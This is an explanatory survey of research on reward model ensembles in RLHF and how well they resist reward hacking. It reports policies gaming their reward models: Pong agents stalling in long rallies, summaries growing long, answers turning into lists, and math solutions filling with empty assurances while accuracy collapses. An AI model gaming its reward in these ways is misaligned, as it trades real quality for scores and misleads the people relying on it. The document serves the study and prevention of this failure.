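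## Reward model ensembles against reward hacking

An ensemble can also supply the reward itself. For many tasks, such as summarising a news article, nobody can write a reward function that measures how good the result is. A reward model instead learns from human judgements to score the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains on those scores. This risks reward hacking, in which the agent earns high scores for behaviour that people would not want.

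### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to compare two performances than to score each one consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained agents in a loop whose three parts run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and a standard algorithm trains it to maximise the reward model's scores.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
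3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

The reward model scores every step of a clip. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

An option that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the person's choices as probable as possible. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

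This system already used an ensemble of three reward models, which Christiano and colleagues trained on different resamples of the comparisons. They put the models' scores on a common scale and averaged them, without lowering the result when the models disagreed. They also used disagreement to choose which clips to show human raters, although this made performance worse on some tasks.

Averaging three reward models did not prevent reward hacking when Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. With fresh comparisons, a person could have rated these rallies lower.

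### Why training finds the errors

Developers use the same approach to train language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy is the language model, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward model scores the finished answer. In most of the experiments below, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

A fixed reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those in its training data, and training the policy moves its answers away from that data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by sorting answers from a training run by whether the preference data supported every token in its context. The reward model picked the better of two answers 75.9% of the time on supported answers and 58.1% on unsupported ones, where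 chance is 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training. Policies exploit learned world models in much the same way.

The usual precaution is a penalty for moving away from the original language model:

reward = score − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability).

If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is β ln 10, which is 0.023 with β = 0.01 and 0.46 with β = 0.2. The average of this logarithm over answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. The penalty applies equally to moves in good and bad directions, so a large β also blocks real improvements. A penalty on disagreement between reward models could be more selective, provided that the models disagree where they are wrong.

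An early test of whether disagreement within an ensemble predicts reward model error was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries. All members started from the same pretrained language model but had different random initial weights in the final layer and different resamples of the data. To know the true error on each comparison, they used labels from another reward model, trained on all the human data. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to 13% of the variation in error rank.

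The average predictions of Gleave and Irving's ensemble were well calibrated. When it gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. The ensemble could therefore estimate reasonably well how often it would be wrong, but it was poor at identifying which predictions were likely to be wrong. In a separate experiment on human comparisons, selecting comparisons to label by how much the ensemble members disagreed worked no better than selecting them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared their pretraining.

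### Pessimistic rewards

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, nevertheless found large benefits from ensembles whose members all started from the same pretrained model. They compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k of one answer:

- mean: (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- worst case: min Rᵢ
- uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance of the Rᵢ

As in the earlier choice between going left and right, the mean can favour an option that a single member greatly overrates, while the two pessimistic rules give it a lower score. The worst-case rule avoids overestimating an answer as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate it.

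Human judgement is too expensive for thousands of test answers, so Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators, a method that Gao and colleagues had introduced. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train much smaller reward models and later scored the results. Coste and colleagues also repeated the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped, since human annotators often disagree. Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data with different random seeds.

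The first experiments tested best-of-n selection, in which an unchanged language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, the gold model scored all three ensemble rules up to about 30% higher than a single reward model on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell as n grew under the mean, but not under the pessimistic rules.

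Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n, which makes sense because PPO can teach the model to write answers that it would almost never have produced before. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline in gold score but did not stop it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

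The uncertainty penalty largely stopped the policy from moving towards answers that some ensemble members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance among the members rose about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximised their mean reward, but only by about 20% when it maximised the uncertainty-weighted reward. Four or five members were enough, and the gains persisted with larger reward models and more data.

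This set-up favours ensembles in one respect, because randomly flipped labels have no pattern and members that fit them differently can partly cancel out each other's errors. Human errors are often systematic. If tired annotators tend to prefer the longer answer, every member can learn that preference.

### Members that differ from pretraining onward

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and tested the suspicion about shared pretraining directly. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five from the same run.

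The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Optimising a policy against one of the models revealed their differences. When two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 answers, their top answers differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run as the model used to select an answer scored that answer too highly, and using larger models did not eliminate this overestimate.

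Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so one ensemble member may score a pair of answers 1 and 2 while another scores them 101 and 102. Both members prefer the second answer by the same margin, yet the variance between their scores for each answer is 2,500, and the minimum always comes from the first member. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this arbitrary offset before combining scores by adding a small training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

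In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary samples from the original policy:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, average | 85.3% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% |

The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than which members were in the ensemble. The mean usually performed best or nearly best, and the minimum was generally worse. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller models on the Reddit task. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores eventually fell for policies trained against many of the single reward models and many of the fine-tune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, this happened only when the reward models were the smallest size.

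Even that result may be too favourable, because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and could miss errors it shares with them. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, to compare answers. Its judgements showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

Some faults survived in every member of the pretrain ensembles, and the policies exploited them:

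- An assistant trained to be helpful learned to write lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had this format, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training against the ensemble, or against any of three of its members, the share was about 50%.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length. The longest series of characters that they shared with the original post, in the same order but with gaps allowed, doubled too. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to this length.
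- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that asserts little contains few errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. The ensemble members disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, where they have data, but far from the data they can all extend the same trend. On the factual task, where every member rewarded short summaries, ensembles gave little benefit.

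Coste and colleagues had concluded that pessimism practically eliminates reward hacking in best-of-n selection, and prevents it in PPO with a small KL penalty. The disagreement comes partly from the labels, which were synthetic in one study and human in the other, and partly from what each group measured. An average score can keep rising while answers turn into lists, especially if the evaluator also gives lists higher scores.

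*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the theory behind both results. If the errors of randomly drawn reward models average out to zero, the true reward of a policy trained on n of them approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. If the models share a bias, adding more of them only makes the result more predictable, and the policy converges to the one that is best under the biased average.

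### Merging the members into one network

Scoring every answer with five reward models takes about five times as much computation as scoring it with one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training several reward models and averaging their weights instead of their outputs, so only one network has to run.

*WARM* averages the weights of reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, aiming to produce a reward model that is more reliable under distribution shift and inconsistent human preferences. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually works poorly, because the same position in each can serve a different function. Averaging works here because, as the paper notes, networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain linearly mode connected, meaning that the networks on a straight line between their weights also perform well.

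However, a merged network gives only one reward estimate, so the designer can't use disagreement between members to penalize uncertainty, or take the minimum of their estimates. The method also depends on shared pretraining, which rules out the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) creates the diversity inside one network. It makes eight copies of certain layers of a language model. One copy processes every token, and a learned router sends each token to a few of the other seven. After training on preferences, a weighted average merges the copies into an ordinary reward model. With PPO on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions with four or six routed copies generally reached higher gold scores than WARM and all three rules from Coste and colleagues. The gold scores still declined after their peak, so the method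 reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

The comparison is limited because the gold model trained on the same preference data as the models it judged. The reward models were also all weak, and the ranking might change with better ones. On one test of helpfulness, the ordinary single reward model agreed with people only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the mean of four models reached 55.0% and the merged model 57.6%. The weight of the always-active copy also mattered. When it was 0.1, the reward model's score rose late in training while the gold score fell.

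### How much a search can gain from errors

Afrin and Shihab calculate how far best-of-K selection can inflate a score. Let z₁ to z_K be the errors in a panel's mean score for K answers to one prompt. Assume that they average zero and that large errors are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution with variance v. The chosen answer's score can't exceed its true quality by more than the largest error. For any λ > 0,

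λ × expected largest error ≤ log(expected sum of e^(λz)) ≤ log K + λ²v/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K).

An error that is the same for all answers to a prompt would add to the overstatement but wouldn't change which answer is selected. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice this bound.

Since v is the variance of one judge's error divided by the effective number of judges, correlation weakens the protection. If each judge's errors have a variance of 1, the bounds are:

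| Answers searched | One judge | Four judges that count as 1.5 | Four independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of answers, doubling only when that number rises from 32 to a million. This is reassuring for best-of-K selection from a fixed language model, but much less so for reinforcement learning, which changes the answers and therefore the distribution of the errors. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the assumption about errors still holds given everything the search has found. They state that the extension doesn't cover full policy training, where that condition can fail.

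The middle column is based on their measurements of real reward models. A panel of four reward models from three model families was equivalent to 1.56 independent reward models for answers from one small language model and 1.49 for answers from another. With 32 answers per prompt, going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

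These figures come from one panel of four judges, so they may reflect which judges were chosen as much as how many there were. Afrin and Shihab also measured the errors against another reward model, and noise in that model looks like error shared by the judges, which could make them seem less independent than they are. But they cite a similar result from an audit by Kohli (2026), in which nine leading language models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

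### Five judges and a checkable answer

A second test by Afrin and Shihab avoids the problem of a noisy yardstick by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five reward models judged them, alone and in every possible combination. On the 120 problems kept for testing, the full panel chose a correct answer this often:

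| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which models the judges' shared influences | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the judges' correlations | 13 |
| Perfect choice | 44 |

No rule was distinguishable from the plain mean, since a lead of one problem in 120 is well within chance. But compared with the average single judge, the panel raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139).

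The last row of the table gives the upper limit for that gain. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 problems, but the plain mean picked a correct one for only 12. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so the judges had to find a rare good answer among many bad ones, and the result may not carry over to stronger models. The theory also failed to give a useful guarantee for this task. With 80 problems for calibration, the bound was no tighter than the range of the scores, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that a tight bound would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

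### Training against a panel of language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used the same mathematics problems to train a policy against a panel instead of just searching. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained without the correct answers. An evaluator received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it assigned to "Yes". At first the model served as its own evaluator, and its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, almost matching training with the true answers.

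When training continued well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as claims that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then added three fixed-weight evaluators from other developers and averaged the four log-probabilities. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The model had learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

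They did not test the minimum or a penalty for disagreement, but averaging logarithms is already somewhat pessimistic. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. A single low probability could therefore have cut the reward sharply, which suggests that few evaluators were still giving low probabilities.

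Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that the errors that carry over from a language-model judge to the model trained on its verdicts are false negatives, correct answers that the judge systematically rejects. When judges share this tendency, the trained model learns to refuse to answer, and using a jury of judges doesn't prevent this. Pessimistic rules could make the problem worse, because if the reward is the minimum of the judges' scores, one judge's low score is enough to reduce it.

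### Remedies that do not depend on disagreement

Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, restricts the policy to answers supported by the preference data used to train the reward model. It uses a second output of the reward model to estimate how likely each token is in that data. If the data doesn't support a token in its context, the value function gives that token the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their normal values, so the policy can move far from the original model as long as it stays within the data. Dai and colleagues report that BSPO prevented reward hacking better than the baselines they tested.

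Unlike an uncertainty penalty, this rule works even if all the reward models would overrate an unfamiliar answer by the same amount. It is less suited to faults that don't require unfamiliar tokens, such as a policy writing longer summaries or more lists.

Rentschler and Roberts then returned to a single evaluator and showed it the true answers to a small share of the training problems, which worked better than using four evaluators without any answers. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

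They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few were enough. Suppose empty phrases raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, but lower it from 0.9 to 0.0001 where the evaluator can detect that the answer is wrong. The reward then rises by 0.095 on 99% of problems and falls by 9.1 on the other 1%, so the average barely changes. The remedy needs at least a few problems with trustworthy answers, which are easy to find in school mathematics but much harder for advice or open-ended writing.
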